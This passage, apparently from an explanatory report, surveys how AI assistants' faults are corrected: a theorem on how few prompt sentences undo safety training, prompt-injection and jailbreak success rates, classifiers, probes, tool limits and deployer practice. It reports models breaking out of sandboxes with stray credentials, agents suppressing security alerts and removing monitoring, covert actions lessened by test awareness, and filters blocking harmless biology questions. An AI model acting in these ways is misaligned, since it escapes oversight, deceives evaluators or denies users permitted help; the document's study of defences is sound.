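A prompt shifts the weights in the way that evidence shifts a belief. If each sentence of the prompt is typical of the bad component, and on average *e*^*β* times as likely under it as under the good one, then *n* such sentences raise the odds of bad behaviour from about *α* to about *αe*^(*βn*). The odds are even when *n* = log(1/*α*)/*β*. The full theorem scores behaviour from −1 to 1 and supposes that the bad component's average score never rises above some negative number *γ*. A prompt of

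(1/*β*)(log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

sentences is then enough to bring the whole model's average score below *γ* + *ε*.

For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues suggest that log(1/*α*) might lie between 18 and 30, and *β* between 5 and 20. If log(1/*α*) is 18, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. With *β* = 5 and *ε* = 0.1, the formula then gives a prompt length of 4.3 sentences, so five sentences would be enough. If further training made the bad component a million times rarer, the attacker would need about three more sentences.

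Other precautions also only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. A protective system prompt adds length in proportion to its own. Sampling several answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of samples. In a conversation, the model's polite refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more in total.

The researchers tested this on Llama 2, a model with 13 billion weights, by fine-tuning a copy to be disagreeable and using the copy's sentences as prompts for the original. About three sentences were enough to make the original disagreeable, roughly as predicted from the fitted values, and a protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that *β* was five times as high after safety training as before. They conjecture that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also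 easier to single out.

A more recent result is compatible with the theorem. According to IT-Online, Mithil Roshan and Shashank Nagesh (2026) cut the success rate of single-message attacks on coding agents from 19.48% to 2.60% by strengthening the agents' security prompts. Attacks spread over several exchanges still succeeded 46.88% of the time, down from 75%.

How widely the theorem applies depends on whether real models contain the component it describes. Any model's output can be divided into a better and a worse part, but the proof also requires that the worse part stay bad whatever the prompt contains and remain distinguishable from the better part sentence after sentence. A model that goes wrong only in certain contexts might have no such part. Nobody can extract the true components from a model, so the experiments used a fine-tuned copy as a stand-in. The theorem also assumes that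 the attacker's prompt can be as long as necessary, and Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory protect the model.

Soatto and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from different idealised assumptions. These results make it unsurprising that a few sentences can undo a great deal of training, but they do not prove that every commercial assistant can be prompted to do anything.

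### Prompt injection

Years of training have not removed models' vulnerability to prompt injection, although its cause is clear. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Any agent that can read private data and act for its user is vulnerable.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained the cause of prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by telling the database in advance which part of a request is the command and which is data, so that nothing in the data can act as a command. A language model has no such division, because it receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next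 one. The agency therefore warned in an advisory of 8 December 2025 that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*.

Separating instructions from data, the fix this explanation implies, is not enough, because the shop wants its assistant to follow the refund policy, which is itself a document full of instructions, but to ignore instructions in a customer's attachment. The two may look alike, so the model has to infer from context who wrote each one and why.

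*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes how the company uses an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, to find weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals do. In the same post, OpenAI concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that promotes software security, still called it an "unresolved problem", according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

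Training has nonetheless made a large difference. In November 2025, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports. (If every attempt had had the same independent chance, at least one in 100 would have succeeded 99% of the time, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others.) Anthropic reports that in a later Gray Swan test, from September 2026, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate with 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

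OpenAI's figures show the same kind of remaining weakness. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions but 97.13% of those hidden in other material, so about one in 35 hidden attempts succeeded.

All these rates depend on the attacks as much as on the model. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts. The same model scored 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added scenarios and attacks and the set-up changed. Anthropic warns that a fixed collection of known attacks can give false reassurance, so it also commissions attackers that learn from their failures. The table gives results for two models, both using extended reasoning. Except in the top row, the figures are shares of all attempts.

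| Test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection of attacks, chance of a success within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Adaptive attacker, computer use | 0.07% | 0.18% |
| Adaptive attacker, coding | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| Stronger adaptive attacker, same coding scenarios | 56.9% | 90.9% |

Opus 5 did not change between the last two rows. Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the model's failure rate rose from 2.7% to 90.9%.

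Real attackers are unlikely to succeed as often as Gray Swan's, who had 200 attempts at each scenario and had trained on the same 40 scenarios. A criminal rarely knows the target so well and risks detection with every attempt. In Fable 5.1's case, a filter redirects some risky-looking requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in the last row went through that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the injected instructions. But customers use the whole system, so the older model's mistakes affect them too.

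Training a model on more attacks may not strengthen its defences if the attacks are too similar, as a 2026 experiment suggests. Researchers used two automated tools to attack Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. When tested against three new attacks, the model trained on the larger set failed in up to 19 of 40 tasks, and the one trained on the smaller set in up to 11. A gap of eight tasks could be chance, but the larger set produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), the researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Each tool kept rewording tricks that had worked, so thousands of examples covered only a few techniques.

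### Teaching principles instead of cases

Models learn more from a training example than how to handle that one input, so the argument from open-ended inputs is weakest where it relies on the opposite assumption. In Bianchi's experiment, a few hundred demonstrations of safe behaviour made models substantially safer on requests they had never seen. If generalisation will decide most of what a model does, a developer can try to teach the principle behind the examples and let the model apply it.

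PIPETTE, a system used to retrain Qwen3-4B on a small scale, gives the attacking tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. It then trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request, without referring to any particular attack. Help Net Security reports that standard attacks on a public set of everyday tasks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their instructions about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weakest tasks. The retrained agent completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.9%, so it had not become overly cautious.

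Anthropic applies the idea to a model's whole character. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values and judgement it wants the model to have and explains why. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, but otherwise prefers judgement to rules, partly because rules fail in situations their writers did not foresee. It also worries that a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations even when this does the person no good, might teach a model that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. The research on emergent misalignment makes that worry reasonable.

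Claude models use the constitution to write training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic says its fine-tuning aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the constitution's values.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment makes the reasoning step explicit. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues gave a model the text of OpenAI's safety policies and had it reason about them while answering prompts. They then removed the policies from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the good examples, so that it learned to recall the relevant policy and apply it. Next, they used reinforcement learning with a grader that could read the policies but not the model's reasoning. A version trained only on unencoded English prompts also became better at resisting harmful requests that were encoded or in other languages.

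A 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the method further from its training examples. Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding a mistake, then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is strong evidence that a principle can carry over to unfamiliar situations. But the trained models also wrote more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so some of the improvement may not extend to real use.

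The evidence for Anthropic's approach is less direct, because successive Claude models differ in many ways besides their training on the constitution, but the trend is encouraging. Help Net Security reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weak sandbox (a sealed environment for running an agent), most of which the model could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 39% of the time, Mythos 5.1 21% and Mythos 5.2 3.1%. During the training of Mythos 5.1, some tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials. Despite its training towards good values, the model generalised this lesson and cheated in related ways in environments that were not part of its training. Anthropic removed the affected tasks from later runs, which may explain part of the improvement.

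Principles also leave the model to decide what they cover. IT-Online describes two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026. In one, a coding agent told not to send Slack messages thought the ban included automated security alerts, and had another agent suppress them. In the other, an agent told a helper to preserve monitoring "as appropriate", and the helper took the phrase as permission to remove it. The first agent applied a specific rule too broadly, while the helper was given room for judgement and judged badly. A developer can add both cases to the next round of training, but new instructions will raise new cases.

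### What is impossible and what is not

For a model that accepts free text, no list of examples, however long, can guarantee its behaviour on inputs outside the list. Better generalisation does not change this, because the developer can check it only by testing more cases. People who say it is impossible to correct a general assistant by example are right on this point.

The same claim is wrong if it means that the assistant must behave badly. A developer whose assistant passes 10,000 representative tests can reasonably expect more than 99.9% of similar conversations to go well, which may be better than the shop's staff manage. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone is trying to cause one. A failure rate of 0.03% is excellent if the failures are stray goblins, but it is poor protection against a thief who can make 10,000 attempts and needs only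 one to succeed.

The argument still allows other kinds of guarantee. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs without listing any, as the theorem about a single self-attention layer does, although nobody has such a proof for how a whole assistant behaves. A deployer can also restrict the task until every input can be listed. If the shop's customers chose from five menus with six options each, there would be only 6⁵ = 7,776 routes through the conversation. The shop could check every route in advance, and the guarantee would hold provided the shop switched off the model's random choices and the developer left the model unchanged. However, customers could no longer explain a problem that the menus left out.

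## Correcting a system from outside the model

Replacing the text box with menus would correct the shop's assistant without changing the model's weights. Nearly all of the shop's remedies work this way, because the shop can't access the weights. Developers also use such remedies when retraining would take too long. They can write instructions, put a filter around the model, restrict what it can do, or go back to an older version.

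### Written instructions

Suppose the shop adds a line to the system prompt that forbids the model from promising refunds after thirty days. The model computes its activations from the whole text, so the line can affect every token of the reply. The change takes effect with the next message and requires only the computation needed to process a few more tokens. Anyone who can write a clear sentence can make or undo the change.

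A model given a corrective line in its prompt also has to follow the rest of the prompt, which may specify a format, a length and a tone. When the model drops one of these instructions, no error message appears, as *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) points out. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews attempts to measure the problem. In one test from 2025, 20 models wrote business reports that had to include up to 500 given words, and even the best model included only 68% of the words when given all 500. In another test, which used instructions from real agent products, the best model followed every instruction in fewer than 30% of cases.

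*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules in a prompt from 10 to 160. By 80 rules, all five models tested broke at least one rule in nearly every answer, however the researchers formatted the list. A model can fail this often while still following most of the rules. If it follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, it follows all of them in only 1.7% of its answers. At 99% per rule, the figure is 45%. Newer models will follow each rule more reliably, but a business with a long prompt should still expect some breaches, and should not rely on the prompt alone to enforce the rule whose breach would do the most damage.

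Models also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. Kutomanov describes a test with 50-turn dialogues in which compliance with a single instruction fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last, and by more than 38% when several instructions applied at once. In another test, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average, so the shop's software could insert the refund rule again just before each reply.

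Users write instructions too, and developers train models to follow the system prompt when the two conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 32 model configurations. They followed the system prompt 85.8% of the time when the user openly challenged a rule and 83.1% when an ordinary-looking request would have broken it. When the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output, such as a fetched web page, they kept to the user's task only about 70% of the time. According to a summary of the benchmark in *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a model that reliably puts the system prompt above the user may still follow conflicting instructions in a tool's output.

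*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the source of an instruction made no difference. A deployer therefore has to repeat these tests after changing models.

An instruction can also change how often the model refuses without making it better at deciding when to. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports this effect for harmful and harmless requests. Suppose the refund assistant in effect gives each request a score, which averages 2 for valid requests and 0 for late ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If it grants everything above 1, it grants 84% of valid requests and 16% of late ones. An instruction to be strict might raise the threshold to 2, and the assistant would then grant only 2% of late requests but refuse half of the valid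 ones. To reduce both kinds of error, the shop has to add information that moves the two averages apart, such as the date of purchase.

An instruction that suppresses a habit leaves it in the weights. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to avoid a concept never named it, compared with 10% of the time when the prompt did not mention it. Yet their text was slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than text written without the instruction. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and would not matter for a concept such as goblins, but it might matter for one such as self-harm, where it was larger.

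*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases where a model used a word its instructions had forbidden. In 40% of these failures, the instruction had made the word clearly less likely, but the feed-forward parts of the late layers pushed towards it more strongly. In others, naming the forbidden word seems to have primed the model to use it. The paper suggests writing "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris", but leaves testing such wordings to future work.

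An instruction therefore has to counter the habit in every reply, and the habit returns when someone removes the instruction, as Codex users could do with the one about goblins.

### Filters trained from written rules

A system prompt relies on the model to obey it. A filter is a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs, so a message that wins over the model may still fail to get past the filter. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, from extracting help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic makes them:

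1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for every category.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating and rewording them and by adding known jailbreak techniques. Another model invents further attacks.
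4. Anthropic fine-tunes language models on the labelled examples and on a large collection of harmless text. One learns to judge the user's input. The other scores the reply as it appears and can stop it in mid-sentence.

The permitted categories matter as much as the restricted ones, because a filter trained only on dangerous chemistry would tend to block all chemistry.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2025 version of the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. The classifiers also increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7% and raised the share of real requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

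Because nearly all requests are harmless, a filter with even a small error rate can wrongly block many of them. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of 100 million harmless requests stops 100,000, and one that wrongly blocks 0.38% stops 380,000. If 1,000 harmful requests also arrive and the filter catches 95% of them, or 950, then at the 0.1% rate more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Raising the catch rate to 100% would stop only 50 more harmful requests, whereas halving the 0.1% error rate would let through 50,000 more harmless ones.

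Attackers had learned to disguise a reply so that it looked harmless to a filter that had not seen the request. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two filters with one that reads the request and reply together. To save computation, it then had one classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more computation. The table compares four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to at least six of the testers' questions; most tests had eight.

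| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

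The first row is a retuned version of the 2025 system, which is why it refuses less than the original did. The savings in computation are clear, and Anthropic estimates that the last design uses about 1% as much computation as the model itself. The gains in security are less certain, because testers found only 21 serious vulnerabilities in all, and the differences between the last three designs could easily be due to chance. Experts outside the bounty programme also beat the third design with universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject.

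A developer can update a filter without retraining the model behind it. Anthropic did so in June 2026, shortly after releasing Claude Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its cybersecurity filter. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Training the filter required examples of the behaviour but no explanation of why the model had complied. The new filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

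Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack that slips slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than ever before. A reporter for Understanding AI set off the filter by asking "What is protein?" (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). Anthropic had expected the filters to act in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported triggering them with standard cancer terminology, according to ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*.

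Anthropic again addressed this excess by rewriting the rules. Over several weeks, it described the harmless uses of biology in more detail, generated new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards just as robust.

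A system can send a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. Fable falls back to an older Claude model, so a wrongful block does less harm to the user. But the user needs to know about the switch. Anthropic at first planned to degrade Fable 5's answers to some requests about building AI models without saying so, and dropped the plan within days after researchers objected that nobody could then trust a test of the model.

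No filter can classify some requests correctly from their text alone. A security professional testing a client's network may make the same request as an attacker, and the difference is whether the client agreed to the test. Anthropic describes such work as "high-risk dual use" and aims to block all of it in Fable 5 until it has better ways to check who is asking. The shop has a similar problem. A filter can detect that a reply promises a refund, but checking whether the promise is wrong requires the order date, which is in a database.

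### Probes as alarms

The first stage in Anthropic's latest design is a low-compute probe on the model's own activations. Probes had a poor record as guides to steering, but flagging cases is easier. The probe only has to rank cases well enough that someone can look at the worst ones. It doesn't have to change the model's answer or indicate what the right answer would be.

In the earlier example with two numbers, steering along the probe's direction hardly changed the answers. But an alarm outside the model, set to sound whenever the first number is above 1, catches 98% of dangerous cases and goes off in 2% of harmless ones.

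A much weaker signal can still be useful if a person checks what it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients' messages are dangerous, and a probe flags 90 of them along with 10% of the harmless ones (990 messages). Adding an urgent warning to the reply to every flagged message would spoil 990 answers to repair at most 90. A nurse who read the flagged messages instead would find 90 of the 100 dangerous cases by reading 1,080 messages rather than 10,000. Each false alarm would then take a minute of the nurse's time instead of frightening a patient.

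Anthropic saw the same effect on real traffic in December 2025, when it ran the new system in the background on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of requests to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, 100 million requests would lead to 5.5 million second-stage checks and 50,000 refusals. The probe alone, at the same threshold, would refuse all 5.5 million. The second stage averages the probe's score with that of a separate classifier, which works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

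Google DeepMind also uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. A probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge each request, because the model being monitored has already computed the activations. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge, with the probe the researchers selected and a simple, older probe design.

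| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Simple averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless short requests flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks in very long inputs missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Attacks reworded to avoid detection missed | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

The simple probe averages its score over every token. The long inputs in the test ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens, mostly harmless code, so one harmful request barely moved the average. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so the surrounding code cannot dilute the signal. The researchers could have trained later versions of the simple probe on long inputs, but in their experiments this cost 22 times as much.

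Kramár and colleagues then combined a probe with Flash. The system accepts a request if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends the cases in between to Flash. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the combination had a lower overall error than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap. Some combinations did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

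In the Gemini results, reworded attacks escaped the selected probe twice as often as they escaped Flash. For attackers who adapt, then, the results do not support Anthropic's argument that internal probes are harder to fool than filters that read text. A probe, like a persona vector, works only on the model it came from. The shop also cannot use a probe's alarm unless the developer offers it as part of its service.

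### Limits on what the system can do

The shop can protect its money without reading the model's activations. Suppose its payment software refuses any credit above $50 without an employee's approval and allows only one credit per order. A customer who manipulates the model can then get at most $50 per order without that approval. The limit applies to every possible conversation because the software checks the amount and the order, not the conversation. The possible inputs are still open-ended, but the model can affect the shop's money in only a few ways, and a programmer can check all of them.

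The limit also holds whatever caused the fault, whether it was a bias toward pleasing a loyal customer, a misreading of the policy or an instruction hidden in an attachment.

Read-only access is the simplest limit. An assistant that can look up orders but not change them cannot corrupt them, though it also cannot correct a misspelt address. It can still reveal what it reads, so a system that handles private data also needs limits on where it can send information.

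Approval steps keep more of the system's usefulness, but they take staff time. If the assistant proposed 10,000 credits a day and each took an employee one minute to check, the shop would need 21 people working eight-hour shifts. It would probably require approval only for large or unusual credits and accept some small losses. Reviewers can also make mistakes, as when a human remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that it was not facing an active school bus.

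In a fixed workflow, ordinary software sets the order of the steps and the model handles only some of them. The shop's software could look up the order, compare its date with today's, and give the model the result to put into words. The thirty-day rule would then be a line of code that works the same way every time. The customer who bought an item for a cancelled wedding would get the same answer as everyone else, unless the software also offered a way to reach a person.

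A small set of permitted configurations also makes faults easier to trace. Paul (2026), in *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe*, controlled a model through six settings, such as when it could use tools and whether it checked its answer, for a total of 729 combinations. If performance drops after a change, the team can see which setting changed. Paul expected software that chose a combination for each task to do better than a single fixed one. On office tasks with one Claude model, the fixed configuration succeeded 96% of the time, while the adaptive controllers succeeded 60% to 62% of the time and used more than twice as many tokens. The adaptive controllers did better on some other pairings of model and task, and there were only 120 tasks, but the experiment suggests that a team can often keep its system simple without losing much. Paul also recommends handing a task to a person when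 the controller's confidence is low.

These controls work only if software enforces the limit. A line in the prompt such as "never issue more than $50" is just another instruction, which the model might not follow. Even a sealed environment may have gaps, and some Claude models used credentials that testers had left outside the models' environment. A limit on tools also can't stop the assistant from promising a refund, because a promise is only text. The limit would block the payment, but the shop would still have to deal with an angry customer who has the promise in writing.

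### Choosing which version runs

A deployer can also avoid some faults by refusing updates. Many developers let customers pin a version, which means requesting a particular release of a model instead of the newest one. The shop's test results then still apply to the model it uses. But the shop misses improvements, including better resistance to attacks, and has to switch when the developer retires the old version.

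A deployed system can change even when its model is pinned. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology filter in August, the model stayed the same, but it began answering many questions that had been going to an older model. A health company that had pinned Fable 5 would have seen its answers change suddenly. To keep the system's behaviour stable, a deployer also has to record the versions of its prompts, documents, tools and filters, some of which belong to someone else.

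Staged release limits the number of people a new fault can reach. Suppose a product handles a million conversations a day and a new version goes wrong in one of every 1,000. If the company gives the new version to 1% of users first, about 10 conversations go wrong on the first day instead of 1,000. The company can then stop the release without knowing the cause of the fault or having predicted it. But somebody has to notice the fault, and a small group of users, like a small set of tests, is unlikely to reveal rare ones.

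Companies also stage releases by type of user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strict filters, while organisations working on security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic checks the organisation instead of the request because a filter cannot distinguish a malicious user from a professional. This excludes researchers who have good reasons but no approval, and makes others wait. OpenAI also chose a staggered release for its GPT-5.6 models, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*.

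If a fault gets through anyway, the company can roll back to the old version. Like pinning, this works without an explanation because people already know how the old version behaves. A rollback takes a day or so, as with GPT-4o, if the old version is still available and compatible with everything built since. It cannot undo what the new version has already done, such as paying credits or sending emails.

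If there is no acceptable older version, the company can withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government responded to the Amazon report by barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July. The suspension stopped the reported misuse of Fable, but it also stopped every other use of the model for nearly three weeks.

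The suspension probably did little for security. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities. One was Kimi K2.7, which nobody could have suspended in the same way because its developer had released its weights. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can publish a corrected version and stop offering the old one, but it cannot make anyone switch or delete their copies. People who run the model themselves can also leave out its filters or fine-tune away its refusals. An honest deployer benefits from having a copy that no developer can change or retire, but has to find and install the fix itself if a fault turns up later.

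## How teams that build on AI models handle faults

Most deployers pay to use a model that runs on its developer's computers, which divides the power to correct a fault among the developer, the deployer and the user. The developer can change the weights, the training data and its own filters. The deployer can change the system prompt, the documents the system retrieves, its tools and the workflow around the model, or switch to another supplier. A user can rephrase the question, complain or stop using the system.

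The person who sees a fault therefore often cannot remove it, and may not be able to describe it usefully either. The shop's customer knows that the assistant promised a refund, but not which policy page it had read. Many products collect only a thumbs up or a thumbs down. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) quotes someone who works on a legal research tool and finds such ratings of little use, because a thumbs down does not show which of several very specific ways an answer went wrong. Users and engineers may also disagree about what a fault is. In the same study, a researcher on voice control for cars described tests in which the person trying the system was delighted when the model did something only roughly related to the request, though the engineers called it a bug.

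The deployer's staff may not be allowed to look at the conversation. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) found that teams at Microsoft struggled with "no-eyes debugging", which meant looking for faults in customers' conversations that privacy rules stopped them from reading. Ordinary software leaves a log when it crashes, but a model can give bad advice without crashing. Some teams had a second model read the conversations and report only how good the answers were. About a quarter of the people surveyed had tried this.

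### Simple systems and frequent checks

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of what deployers do. It covers agents, which are systems in which a model carries out a task in several steps, usually with tools. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses that described a system in production or in a pilot.

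Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. The other three used open models because their heavy use would have made a closed one too expensive, or because regulations stopped them from sharing sensitive data. Fourteen of the 20 did no fine-tuning. Five fine-tuned on example answers, at least for some clients, and one used a model trained with rewards.

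Two teams said that the models they bought already met their needs. Others pointed to the work that fine-tuning takes, especially when the developer upgrades the base model. The earlier fine-tuning changed only the old model's weights, so the team has to fine-tune the new model and test it again.

Prompts, tools and tests adapted to one model can break when the model is upgraded, so one team kept old models running beside the new ones. At Microsoft, 40.4% of respondents reported trouble moving to a new model. Although a prompt is quick to rewrite, one manager told Nahar and colleagues that any change of model or prompt meant going through everything again.

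People did most of the prompt writing themselves. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 34% wrote their prompts entirely by hand and 45% wrote them with a model's help, while only 9% used software that searches for a better prompt automatically. The interviewed teams preferred methods they could read and quickly change.

The teams also limited how much their agents did without human intervention. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the main steps in advance. One system, which helps clinicians get insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides only how to carry out each step. Another system investigates technical incidents and writes bug reports for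 engineers, but cannot change the live system. Most deployers (66%) accepted response times of minutes or longer.

Human judgement was the most common means of evaluation, used by 74%, while 52% used a model to judge the answers. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. In two of these teams, the judge rated its confidence in each answer, and experts checked the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the others. Without the random sample, experts would never see the wrong answers that the judge had rated with high confidence.

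Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected answers. They relied on users' reactions, comparisons between versions and monitoring. In some fields the right answer arrives late or is expensive to establish. An insurance agent's mistakes, for example, may show up only as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. But a team without a benchmark will find it hard to show that a correction works on new inputs, and even harder to show that it changed nothing else.

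The percentages are uncertain. The researchers found their first interviewees through professional contacts and publicised the survey mainly at events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and on social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Every survey question was optional, and 60 people answered the one about steps, 53 the one about prompts and only 31 the one about evaluation. Even if those 31 had been a random sample, the true share relying on human evaluation could plausibly lie between 57% and 86%. The study also left out abandoned projects, so it cannot show that simple designs made the others succeed. Pan and colleagues offer their results as evidence of how teams think, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

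The best models available to those teams were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Current models can work alone for much longer, so teams may have relaxed their step limits since. The objection to fine-tuning is more likely to hold today, because developers still replace their models every few months.

### Test results that nobody can act on

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025, in organisations ranging from tiny start-ups to large corporations. Most built products on other companies' models. Seventeen of the 19 described what the researchers call the results-actionability gap, in which they had evaluated their product and found shortcomings but could not use the findings to improve it.

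User testing can reveal a fault without showing how to fix it. A team building a chatbot to support training asked a variety of people to try it, and a young Black woman found it patronising. The team had not noticed this and accepted that she was right, but they could not tell from her reaction whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the answers or the order of the conversation.

The other cause is that a product has many interacting parts, so even a precise low score may not identify which one is at fault. The product's answer depends on the prompt, the model, the randomness in its word choice, the search that fetches documents and the amount of text that search passes on. One participant explained that a fault may come from a combination of six things, and that the team then has to write a separate set of tests to find the cause.

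At a company that makes case management software, designers, product managers and engineers meant different things by "quality". They settled on measuring groundedness, which is whether an answer comes from the customer's own documents, partly because it was the option they objected to least. One of them, who said the company was "collecting data without a plan", asked what it would do if the score came out at 0.5. The best answer was that it would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product.

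A better diagnosis would have helped the chatbot team but done little for this company, because nobody there had decided what score was too low or who would have to act on it. Another participant described teams that learned of a fault late in development and released the product anyway, and nobody ever paid for the repair.

Van der Maden and colleagues propose three strategies, drawn from the teams that coped best:

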